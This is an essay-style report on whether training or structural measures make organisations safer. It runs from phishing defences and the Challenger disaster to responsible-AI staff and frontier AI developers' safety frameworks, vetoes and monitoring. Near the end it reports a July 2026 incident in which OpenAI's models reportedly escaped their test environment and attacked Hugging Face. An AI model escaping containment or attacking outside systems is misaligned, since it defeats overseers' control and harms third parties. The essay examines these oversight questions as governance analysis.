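In 2022 attackers targeted employees of the internet company Cloudflare with a fake login page. Three employees entered their passwords, according to Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). The attackers had also prepared to steal the temporary codes that many companies use as a further check, but Cloudflare staff used security keys instead, so the stolen passwords were not enough to log in. A very similar attack at about the same time succeeded against the technology company Twilio.

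Cloudflare sells security products, and evidence from two companies is weaker than a trial, but a larger example supports its account. In 2018 Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had required staff to use security keys since early 2017, and that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. Google had other defences too, so the keys may not be the only reason. But how the keys work is well understood, and they don't rely on the employee recognising a phishing attempt.

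Ho and colleagues likewise suggest that companies would probably get more for their money from technical protections than from the training they now buy. They add that security keys and password managers can be awkward to use and protect against only certain kinds of phishing. A security key doesn't help, for example, if someone opens a file containing malware.

### Adding training to a barrier

An invented example shows how much training adds once a barrier is in place. A company has 1,000 staff, and each has a 2 per cent chance of making a dangerous slip in any month, such as giving a password to a fake website. The company can expect 20 slips a month. A course that cuts each person's chance by a quarter leaves 15, and a barrier that stops 95 per cent of slips lets through 1. With both, the company can expect 0.75 slips a month to get through.

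| Protection | Slips that get through in a month | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Almost 100% |
| Training | 15 | Almost 100% |
| Barrier | 1 | 63% |
| Both | 0.75 | 53% |

The last column is calculated as if people slip independently. With the barrier, each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of a slip that gets through (2 per cent × 5 per cent), so the chance of at least one among 1,000 people is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Adding training lowers it to about 53 per cent. Training prevents five harmful slips a month without the barrier and one every four months with it.

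Cutting slips by a quarter is also optimistic. In San Diego the reduction was closer to a tenth, which would leave 18 slips a month without a barrier.

The course still removes a quarter of the remaining harm with or without a barrier, and preventing three successful attacks a year may save far more than the course costs. But if a single successful attack would be a disaster, neither row with a barrier is good enough. A second barrier that stopped 95 per cent of what passed the first would cut the monthly chance of a successful attack to about 5 per cent, provided the two failed independently. However, two barriers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off both.

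The most valuable training may be for the few people who run the barrier. If an administrator switches it off for one day in 20, the expected number of slips that get through rises from 1 a month to 1.95. Teaching the administrators to keep it on would cut that number by 0.95, about twice as much as training all 1,000 staff would (0.49). If the barrier were always on, improving it to stop 97.5 per cent of slips would cut the number by 0.5 a month, twice as much as training all staff would (0.25).

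### Barriers that people switch off

People design barriers, maintain them and decide when to make exceptions. RaDonda Vaught overrode the safeguard on the hospital's drug cabinet, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking in its self-driving car. Strong login technology is also little help if a caller can talk staff into bypassing it. In 2023 hackers reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by persuading its help desk to reset an employee's login. Rozema and Davis cite an estimate that the attack cost the company $100 million.

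Nuisance alarms lead people to override barriers. If the release software blocks launches because one team writes the version number with a hyphen and another without, engineers will soon ask for a bypass, and they will also use it when the versions really differ. The person who writes the software has to understand how the teams work, and someone has to keep updating it as the teams change.

An automatic control can also be a hazard. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, to compensate for the handling effects of larger engines. The software relied on a single sensor, and in 2018 and 2019 faulty readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people, even though the pilots tried to counteract the software.

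### How organisations get used to danger

Boeing completed the required safety assessments before the 737 MAX entered service. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that organisations can follow every safety process and still drift towards disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. It means people gradually come to accept a practice that breaks a safety standard, because each time they do it nothing terrible happens.

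Before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Every flight that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by that night those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

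Barkett and colleagues identify four causes that recur in such cases. Pressure to deliver discourages caution, and past success makes it look unnecessary. Information about danger gets stuck in one part of the organisation. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators had grown used to handling faults informally, so warnings did not reach people who could have acted on them. Finally, outside overseers lose their independence. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers.

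The developer with the outdated test could drift in the same way. The first time, the team argues for an hour about whether one week of extra training matters. After several launches without trouble, three weeks seems normal and the team no longer discusses it. Every safety report still has the required signature, and new engineers learn that the testing rule allows for some judgement.

Barkett and colleagues chose disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so they left out organisations that had similar habits but no disaster. They acknowledge that their cases can't show how often drift ends in failure, and that staff at AI developers are more alert to such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were. They also say that changes to developers' safety policies could reflect learning instead of drift. They suggest checking whether policies change when new safety evidence appears,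 which would point to learning, or loosen when a competitor releases something, which would point to drift.

In each disaster the structure was weak at a specific point, so these cases do not show that structural measures are useless. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch could not stop it, and the people certifying the 737 MAX worked for its manufacturer. Better training for the Challenger engineers would have changed little, since they already knew about the danger. Barkett and colleagues mostly recommend structural remedies, such as a safety team with the power to halt a launch and a rule requiring new evidence of safety at each stage of a release. But even a strong structure can gradually weaken, and only people who remember its purpose are likely to object.

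### What a safety culture permits

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes culture as a "permitting frame". A good safety culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the decision will hold only if the airline has already accepted that safety can cost it money. When a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

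Appointing an official critic has a similar weakness. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, experiments found that assigning people to argue the opposite case had limited effects when colleagues knew the dissent was only part of the procedure. A critic also needs information, protection and influence over the decision.

Large internet companies decide in advance when reliability takes priority over new features. Their site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, agree with managers on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If the target is 99.9 per cent availability, the budget is about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. A team that has used up its budget is expected to delay new features until the service is stable. Managers can usually overrule this, but they have to explain the decision afterwards in a written review.

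An AI developer could adopt the same approach by deciding in January that an outdated test postpones any launch by two days. The engineer on Monday evening would then need to show only that the versions differ, not that three weeks of training matter. But managers might be less willing to keep this promise than one about outages, because an outage annoys paying customers within minutes, whereas a badly tested model may cause no visible harm for years, or may harm people who never paid the company.

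### When one can replace the other

A barrier can largely replace training when a machine can detect the slip. Staff with security keys still need to know how to report a lost key, but their accounts no longer depend on spotting every fake login page. Similarly, if software reliably compares version numbers, a developer can use its training course to cover something else.

Training is a poor substitute for a barrier when many people can make the same mistake and one mistake is enough to cause harm. Even if a course halved each employee's monthly chance of a slip from 2 to 1 per cent, a company of 1,000 could still expect ten slips a month. Choosing only careful staff would help, but over half of the San Diego employees clicked eventually.

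Training also needs organisational structure to support it. An engineer who has learned to recognise an inadequate test can do little without a reviewer to tell and time to repeat the test. Kalev and colleagues found that diversity training worked better where someone was responsible for meeting the diversity goal, and Dyreborg and colleagues found that safety training had little effect by itself. A company that can provide only one should usually start with the structure.

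But structure depends on skilled people wherever the danger is new or hard to define. In the 15-month phishing trial, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes. Over the trial's last five months, the company could have used staff reports to detect 252 large phishing campaigns. Software sorted the reports, so specialists had to examine only one or two a day. The button was useful only because some staff could recognise suspicious emails, and without it the company would probably have missed many of their warnings.

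Safety testing at an AI developer needs a similar combination. Software can confirm that the testers used the right version of the model, but a person has to notice that its answers were strangely evasive or that the testers stopped after one afternoon. Training should therefore concentrate on these judgements, using real past tests, and the developer should make sure each doubt reaches somebody who can act on it.

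The release software would block the launch on Monday evening, and the release manager would probably ask for an exception. Whoever can grant it needs to understand how a model can change in three weeks, and their job should not depend on launching on Tuesday.

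## Responsible-AI training and ethics roles in technology companies

Technology companies already employ people to raise doubts about a product before launch. This work, usually called responsible AI, covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, and most large companies took it up around 2018. Few of these employees can postpone a launch. They train, advise and try to persuade their colleagues, so their experience shows how much training and persuasion can achieve inside companies that build AI.

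Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of this work from 2019 to August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft. The review found that staff have become more aware of responsible AI and that the work has become more routine in companies. In the early studies, developers often looked for bias only after a public complaint, or came across it by chance. Studies since 2023 describe specialist staff, regular tests and standard documents.

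More than 120 of the studies report that staff lack the knowledge or training to do the work well. More than 120 also report that companies put building and launching products first, so at least half of the studies must describe both problems.

### What the studies can show about conduct

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each. Surveys featured in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only two ran controlled experiments.

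Interviews can explain why a team skipped a test and whose approval it needed for a delay, but they are a poor way to learn how many teams skip tests, and they can't show whether a new practice prevented any harm. Nearly all of this research relies on interviews, so it records what people say about their work and very little about what they do.

A developer who had never thought about fairness in 2019 may call it a priority in 2024 and still test models in the same way. Researchers studying this growth in awareness have also mostly compared different groups of people in the earlier and later years. One researcher instead interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but this was their impression and not a measurement.

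The complaints about training and support have a similar weakness, because responsible-AI staff want bigger budgets and so have a reason to describe the current ones as too small. But very different researchers have heard the same complaint for six years, sometimes from people outside the ethics teams. The complaint is probably true of many companies, though nobody can say how many.

### Knowing the subject without knowing the methods

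Developers' awareness of responsible-AI issues has grown faster than their skill in handling them. Deng and colleagues describe developers who tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other information. Others ran every fairness test in a software toolkit without understanding how the tests differed, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another study, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

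A short course on such tools could make this worse, because a team with a reassuring chart may stop looking for problems. The engineer who finds the version mismatch needs to know how much three weeks of extra training can change a model, which a course on fairness or integrity is unlikely to cover.

Many of the studies recommend more education, at university or at work, but few have tested any. The reviewers highlight learning on the job from mentors and colleagues, which at least concerns the products people are working on. Universities can also tie training to students' own work. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctoral programme at Oxford in which students take three lecture courses on ethics and data rules, then assess the ethical effects of every project they undertake. The only evidence of its success comes from the reflections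 of two students, who were also the paper's lead authors. They accepted that it was too early to know whether the training would change how students behaved as researchers.

### A code of ethics tested on developers

One of the few experiments on software developers is older than any study in the review. In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The same year, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked how they would respond (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). Participants who were told to consider the code answered much like the control group.

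The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the researchers split the 168 people evenly, they could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.43 or more. To detect one of 0.13, the effect of honesty oaths in the studies by Zickfeld and colleagues, they would have needed about 930 people in each group. Many participants may also have already known the proper answer, which would leave the code little to add. But people give up nothing by answering ethically about an imaginary project, so a code that doesn't change those answers seems unlikely to lead a real team to delay a launch.

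According to NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said that keeping the code of ethics up to date was still admirable, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, reports that participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. If the finding holds, a course built around real launches that went wrong should work better than a list of principles.

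Few researchers ran follow-up experiments. Most turned from developers' judgement to the organisations where developers worked and the people hired there to handle ethics.

### Ethics owners

In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published a study of "ethics owners", the staff in Silicon Valley companies whose job is to handle ethical problems and turn public pressure into new company practices. They argued that three common beliefs worked against these staff: that every problem has a technical solution, that talented engineers can be trusted to make good decisions, and that a company can do only what the market rewards. Some of the staff they studied had instructions to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, but not to search for harm.

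Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners about which company structures helped or hindered their work. Many described companies that acted only under outside pressure and did not reward staff for this work. The jobs were also insecure. Google dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020, during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, although the company said she had resigned. Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in 2023 and, according to *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), said that people in product teams now did this work. Staff in product teams hear about problems earlier, but they also report to the managers whose launches they may need to question.

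*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of AI ethics work in technology companies. It draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics. More than 150 people were approached, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements. The interviewees said that colleagues were mostly friendly and willing to help, but that they themselves had no authority to require anything, so they relied on tact, allies and favours. One would find out which member of a product team had the most influence before presenting any results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

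Employers seem to have expected that responsible-AI staff would need to ask colleagues for cooperation. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) analysed 79 advertisements for responsible-AI jobs and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They list skills such as business acumen and dealing with stakeholders for managers, and relationship building for directors.

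The accounts of the four interviewees outside the field are a useful check on those of the others. One, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms.

### What engineers do about their concerns

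Most engineers have no ethics role, and what they can do about a concern depends on how much of the business it calls into question. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work with software and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer noticed an error in a simulation of construction cranes. The company, which had seen several serious crane accidents in the news, investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake.

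On another project, the same engineer was told to round off the map coordinates of houses, which would wrongly deny some owners flood insurance. The engineer suggested that the software could return "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client did not care, and the manager threatened to fire the engineer, who resigned. Both problems had simple technical solutions, but the people in charge wanted one only on the first project.

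Some engineers had more success when they presented an ethical concern as a practical one. A researcher who worried about software that identifies strangers' faces told managers that the team was too small to build it, and the project switched to checking whether two photographs show the same person. Others threatened to quit. One refused to install a rushed update to hospital software and told the manager to write a formal warning or fire him, and the managers reconsidered. Resigning had mixed results. One project probably collapsed without its only skilled programmer, while another company hired a replacement.

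People with savings or no dependants found it easier to object. Those on work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. A few people said a friendly boss made objecting harder because they did not want to spoil the relationship.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. A survey of 421 developers suggests they are common, since more than half had felt regret about the social impact of something they worked on at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Lack of power is not the only problem. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 AI developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Training could help them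 recognise these decisions.

The version mismatch is a plain mistake, like the crane error. But correcting it takes two days that the launch team doesn't want to lose, so managers may treat it more like the insurance problem.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

Google has tried to change the habits of whole teams through "moral imagination" workshops. Its staff ran more than 70 of them for about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Moral imagination is the ability to notice that one's own view of a decision is incomplete and to imagine other views. Many engineers now leave the ethical effects of their products to managers or lawyers, and the organisers want them to see these effects as part of their own job.

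*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop that teams volunteer for, usually because a manager or team member suggests it. A facilitator first meets that person to learn about the project. The workshop lasts one or two days and begins with the team discussing what it hopes the product will achieve and which values matter most. Members then look for places where their current plans conflict with those values.

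Next, the facilitators present a story, written for that team, about the product five or ten years in the future, which ends on a cliffhanger. Team members play people with a stake in the outcome, such as users or regulators, and argue against one another. They also go through a list of possible harms and think of alternative plans, then practise weighing conflicting values, using simplified moral theories as tools. At the end they write "responsibility objectives", specific tasks such as an investigation or a design change, which they can add to the documents that set the team's goals and the product's requirements.

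Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, describe common problems in ethics workshops. Some engineers arrived expecting a lecture or a punishment, often because of earlier compulsory training. Others agreed that an issue mattered but said it was the policy or legal team's responsibility. In one workshop, a senior manager dominated the morning and defended decisions he had already made. The facilitators asked everyone to write down their views before speaking, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging him. Groups of more than 20 tended to make shallower commitments than groups of the recommended 8 to 16.

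Nobody measured whether the workshops changed the products. The evidence consists of facilitators' notes and planning documents, interviews, and one researcher's observations of ten workshops. Follow-up with teams was inconsistent. All the researchers had worked for Google, and they acknowledge that they may have judged their own programme too favourably. In 2023 the organisers said they were studying its effectiveness separately, but the 2026 paper still includes no formal evaluation.

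Google could have run a randomised trial by choosing at random which of the volunteering teams had to wait for the training. With 35 teams in each group, the trial could reliably have detected only a large effect, of about 0.67 standard deviations or more, but a null result would still have been evidence against an effect that large.

Teams that wrote their objectives into planning documents were still discussing them later, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. Those teams may have been keener from the start, however. In one case, a reorganisation made a team's objectives obsolete, but other teams kept discussing the issues because of a presentation and an internal website the team had made.

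A workshop six months before the launch could have led the AI developer's team to write, "If training continues after the safety tests, we repeat them." The engineer could then have pointed to the team's own plan on Monday evening. A workshop scheduled for the week before the launch would probably not have happened, since facilitators found that teams under deadline pressure tended to postpone taking part when it mattered most.

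### Why persuasion stalls before a launch

Managers who are friendly to ethics staff can later refuse their requests, even if their views on ethics haven't changed. Interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest several reasons. Product managers control the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to impress investors. Teams often consult ethics staff only after training a model, when any change is expensive. One interviewee thought most of the annoyance over late objections would disappear if teams consulted ethics staff earlier.

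People who ask for safety changes also need more evidence than people who oppose them. Everybody can see what a company loses by delaying a product, but the harm the delay might prevent is uncertain. An intern at a large company had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by making it safer and less engaging. He never saw anybody produce proof that strong. Companies that judge teams by revenue or user numbers will not record the harm those teams prevent.

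Persuasion depends on relationships, which take time to build and which a reorganisation can suddenly end. One intern had three bosses in three months. Each request uses up some goodwill, so ethics staff have to save their objections for the worst cases. Offering to improve the product doesn't work close to a deadline, because repeating the test may produce the same model two days late.

Whether a test takes place depends heavily on who has to do the persuading. Suppose four managers each have a say in whether to delay a launch for a test. In one company, the ethics specialist must get all four to agree to run it. In another, the test is compulsory unless the launch team gets all four to agree to skip it. The table shows how often the test takes place in each company if the managers decide independently.

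| Chance that each manager favours the test | Specialist must persuade all four | Launch team must persuade all four |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, months before the launch | 41% | Over 99% |
| 30%, the night before | 1% | 76% |

The managers hold the same opinions in both companies, but the test has about a 41 per cent chance of taking place in the first, where a single refusal stops it (0.8⁴), and about a 76 per cent chance in the second, where a single refusal keeps it in place (1 − 0.7⁴). Real managers influence one another, which would narrow the gap. The advantage also shrinks if one executive can grant an exception alone. The test would then take place only 30 per cent of the time on the last night, so a rule like this needs a second person outside the launch team to approve exceptions.

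### Changes that helped

Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible AI depends less on particular tools than on how companies organise the work. They recommend making it part of product reviews and final pre-launch checks, naming the people responsible, giving them staff to help and setting up a clear route for raising concerns. The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others.

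Starting early has reasonable support, because several of Ali's interviewees had seen suggestions made at the design stage change a product's direction. Rewarding the work may also help. In the early studies, staff documented their models out of personal commitment, if at all. Some companies now count good documentation in performance assessments, and staff there keep it up although it is laborious. However, many practitioners mention the risk that staff will write documents that satisfy the assessment but are not useful to anyone.

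Law seems to be the strongest influence on what practitioners prioritize. In four surveys that asked them to rank their concerns, privacy came first. It also has the most developed law behind it, and European practitioners often say they learned about it from the EU's data protection rules. An ethics specialist who can cite a law does not have to rely on colleagues' goodwill. Privacy is also an older and more familiar idea than algorithmic fairness, which might explain some of its lead.

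There is less direct evidence for giving ethics staff the power to require changes before a launch. Ali's interviewees wanted this power, but few had worked anywhere that offered it, and nobody has compared companies with and without it. The best support comes from other fields, such as the study by Kalev and colleagues in which assigning responsibility increased diversity more than training did. A review board without such power can easily become ceremonial. Deng and colleagues report that algorithm review boards are rare and often lack clear authority.

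Many practitioners win support by arguing that responsible AI protects the company's reputation and profits. This gets them resources, but it also gives managers a reason to stop the work when it no longer benefits the company. Several researchers warn that companies then choose measures that look good.

Most of these studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and the review identifies frontier AI developers as a gap for future research. The work may be easier at those developers because some questions about safety testing have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the testers used the release version. Fairness specialists often had no such clear standard. When they recommended a test, engineers would ask whether the target was 80 or 85 per cent, and often nobody could say. It is similarly hard to settle whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous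 ability, so the person who raises that question may still have to persuade everyone else.

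## How frontier AI developers divide responsibility for safety

Someone who doubts a test has less persuading to do if the company has decided in advance who can postpone a launch and on what grounds. Frontier AI developers publish some of these decisions in safety frameworks, partly because California law and an EU code now call for such frameworks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks devote only a line or two to staff training, mostly about information security, and much more to who reviews and approves a model and which technical barriers contain it.

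### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has some of the most detailed rules on who is responsible for safety within AI developers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories agree to assign four responsibilities. Executives are responsible for managing the risks, though they can delegate this to people such as the head of research. A board or similar independent body oversees the executives. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk work, and cannot also run research or product development. Internal auditors or outside assessors check that the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

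In the experiments on accountability, people who had already committed to an opinion tended to defend it. The ban on combining monitoring with research addresses this problem. For example, an executive who has promised the board a new model by spring is badly placed to judge whether it is safe.

Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's signs of one are that leaders explain the framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Other signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so, that they use the reporting channels, and that the company acts on their reports.

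A company could improve its survey results by running a course on its reporting channels the month before the survey. To show that it acted on a report, it would have to point to a change, such as a different launch date. Most of the signs concern how leaders respond to bad news, so a developer couldn't produce them just by teaching staff to care more about safety. But the public can check very little of this. Signatories to the code give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI publishes only a summary of the one it wrote for the code.

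### Grades for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI graded twelve companies' published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

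Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent. It describes building risk awareness into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of danger, and holding regular safety drills. xAI received 50 per cent, the same as Anthropic, after writing that it may survey employees about the developments they expect.

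Of these practices, drills are the most likely to show how people behave, because managers can watch whether staff follow the emergency plan. The other practices are harder to judge from outside, and the researchers graded only whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it. xAI scored 50 per cent for risk culture but 5 per cent for risk treatment, which covers security and safeguards, so a company can apparently earn a respectable culture mark with a few sentences.

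The frameworks describe launch decisions better than they describe who checks them. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead. But the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Risk governance also had the widest gap between the median company (20 per cent) and the best practices combined (75 per cent). The researchers suggest that companies could borrow much of this from banks and airlines but have not, whereas the right methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. They add that a company with a thin framework may have better internal arrangements than the framework shows.

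### A named officer and two legal entities

Anthropic gives the most responsibility to one role, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and launch decisions and makes sure the scaling policy has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having this officer, but couldn't tell whether the officer makes the risky decisions or checks other people's. The EU code is meant to prevent that ambiguity.

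Anthropic scored 90 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up. It offers anonymous reporting and promises not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from publicly criticising its safety. It also commits to outside reviews roughly once a year, but these check whether staff followed the procedure, not whether the outcome was safe. In the case of the engineer with mismatched version numbers, a reviewer might confirm that somebody had signed the report without asking whether the old test still applied.

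These grades seem to reflect an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. While SaferAI was finishing its study, Anthropic released a third version that dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. SaferAI notes that Anthropic explained the change, which other companies had not always done when weakening a commitment.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 assigns responsibility mainly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code, with the Irish company's directors overseeing risk for EU purposes. This establishes which company a regulator can fine, but it is the older Preparedness Framework that describes who decides on launches. SaferAI gave that framework's Safety Advisory Group a score of 90 per cent but pointed out that OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the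 group.

The May framework mentions staff training only as a defence against insider threats. OpenAI describes no course that teaches engineers to recognise an inadequate safety test.

For models under EU law, OpenAI will update the safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. But an engineer cannot tell whether three more weeks of training had that effect without repeating the test. A rule that required a new test after any further training would be much easier to apply.

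### Safety staff and embedded safety

AI companies often say that safety is embedded across all their teams. An outside estimate put the number of safety staff at four frontier AI developers at 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 per cent. The companies objected to the estimate.

Any count of safety staff depends on who qualifies. An engineer who builds sandboxes full-time, for example, may belong to an infrastructure team. Some safety work also relies more on computing power than on staff. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. The authority of safety staff also matters more than their number, because three people who can stop a launch may achieve more than three hundred who can only advise.

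But the claim that safety work is "embedded" in product and research teams is hard to disprove, which makes it a convenient answer. A company could support it by publishing how many people in those teams work mainly on safety testing, and whether anyone outside a team's management can overrule the team.

OpenAI moved towards embedding safety work in other teams in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. Senior staff in separate teams took over the work, according to Goryachev's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report.

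Specialists who sit with researchers can hear about problems earlier and may find it easier to get a test repeated. But Kalev and colleagues found in their study of diversity programmes that goals progressed most where somebody was responsible for them. At a company organised like this, the engineer on Monday evening might have to find out who is now responsible for the biological weapons test before asking whether it still applies. The merger also makes the EU code's separation of roles harder to follow, unless the person who monitors risk works outside the combined department. OpenAI's public summary doesn't identify that person.

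### Vetoes, dissent and performance reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out a design that combines personal responsibility with structural measures more clearly than any framework above. It concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Before starting or continuing a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, staff should write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI calls full safety cases of the kind used in aviation an "aspirational north star", so it does not expect to reach that standard yet.

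*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The training team writes the case, explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and judging the risk separately, and the training team must respond.

The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take both into account. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors and the board's safety committee can examine the safety case, and the company should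 publish its findings after a serious incident.

The design does well on two of the conditions that made accountability useful in the experiments, timing and power. The leaders know before the run starts that they will have to justify it, and they can stop it. The dissent also makes them consider how the team reasoned while they can still change the plan.

The design is weaker in its choice of audience. The training team knows that the head of research and the chief scientist probably want the run to go ahead, because their job is to produce new models. The head of safety may be more sceptical, but that veto will be less effective if its holder reports to a research executive. With three vetoes, each leader may also assume that another will catch the problem, as bystanders in an emergency sometimes do.

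In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued for giving more people vetoes, including the board and technical staff, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. How much this would help depends on whether the new people know anything the others don't. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety case has a serious flaw, and there is a 60 per cent chance that a careful reader could detect it from the documents. If three leaders each independently have a 50 per cent chance of spotting a detectable flaw, the chance that at least one catches it is about 53 per cent (0.6 × 0.875). Adding a fourth leader who reads the same documents raises the chance to 56 per cent. Keeping three leaders but adding a good dissent that makes the flaw detectable 80 per cent of the time raises it to 70 per cent.

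Technical staff might also be worth adding, since they may know about problems missing from the documents. The dissent will be less useful if its writer treats it as a formality or expects to work for the training team next year.

The effect of performance reviews depends on what they reward. A leader whose bonus falls with every recorded incident has a reason to classify incidents as minor, while one judged on the honesty of the safety case and how quickly the team reported trouble has a reason to look for problems. Even this second kind of review will have little influence if the leader gains much more from finishing the model on time.

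The automatic pause doesn't depend on anyone's motives, since the run stops if everyone is asleep. However, a tired engineer could acknowledge an alert without dealing with it, and the run would continue.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants to keep unalterable records of what its agents do. These would give investigators better evidence than people's recollections. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of a finished model, so they would not help an engineer just before a launch.

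### The warnings before July

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, suggests that individual responsibility may achieve little without authority. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to a New York Times investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

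These employees noticed the danger, thought it was serious and told people with the power to act, which is all an ethics course could ask of them. Training more employees to do the same would presumably have led only to more warnings. The account comes from unnamed employees, though the reporters saw the messages. Nobody can be sure that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

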